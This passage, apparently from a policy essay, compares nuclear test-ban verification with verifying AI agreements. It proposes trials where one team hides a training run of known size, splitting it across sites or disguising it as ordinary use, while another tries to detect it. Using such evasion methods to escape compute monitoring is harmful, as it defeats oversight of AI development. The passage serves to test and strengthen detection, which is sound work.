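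The most useful trials would include deliberate attempts to cheat. For decades the American weapons laboratories argued about using cavities to muffle explosions of several kilotons, but they never tested one that large in a cavity. Testing whether monitors would notice a hidden training run should be much easier. One team could try to hide a run of known size in a data centre while another tried to find it. The first team could also split the run among ten sites or imitate ordinary use, to show how much each method lowered the chance of detection. The trials would need repeating as algorithms and chips improved, and governments would have to keep some details secret to avoid teaching others how to evade detection.

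Governments could also use trials to delay an agreement. In the 1980s, some American officials favoured the CORRTEX cable method partly because negotiating over it would postpone a comprehensive ban. AI trials could serve the same purpose if governments kept asking for more experiments. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how large a hidden run the system must detect and how often, although opponents could still try to change that standard after seeing the results.
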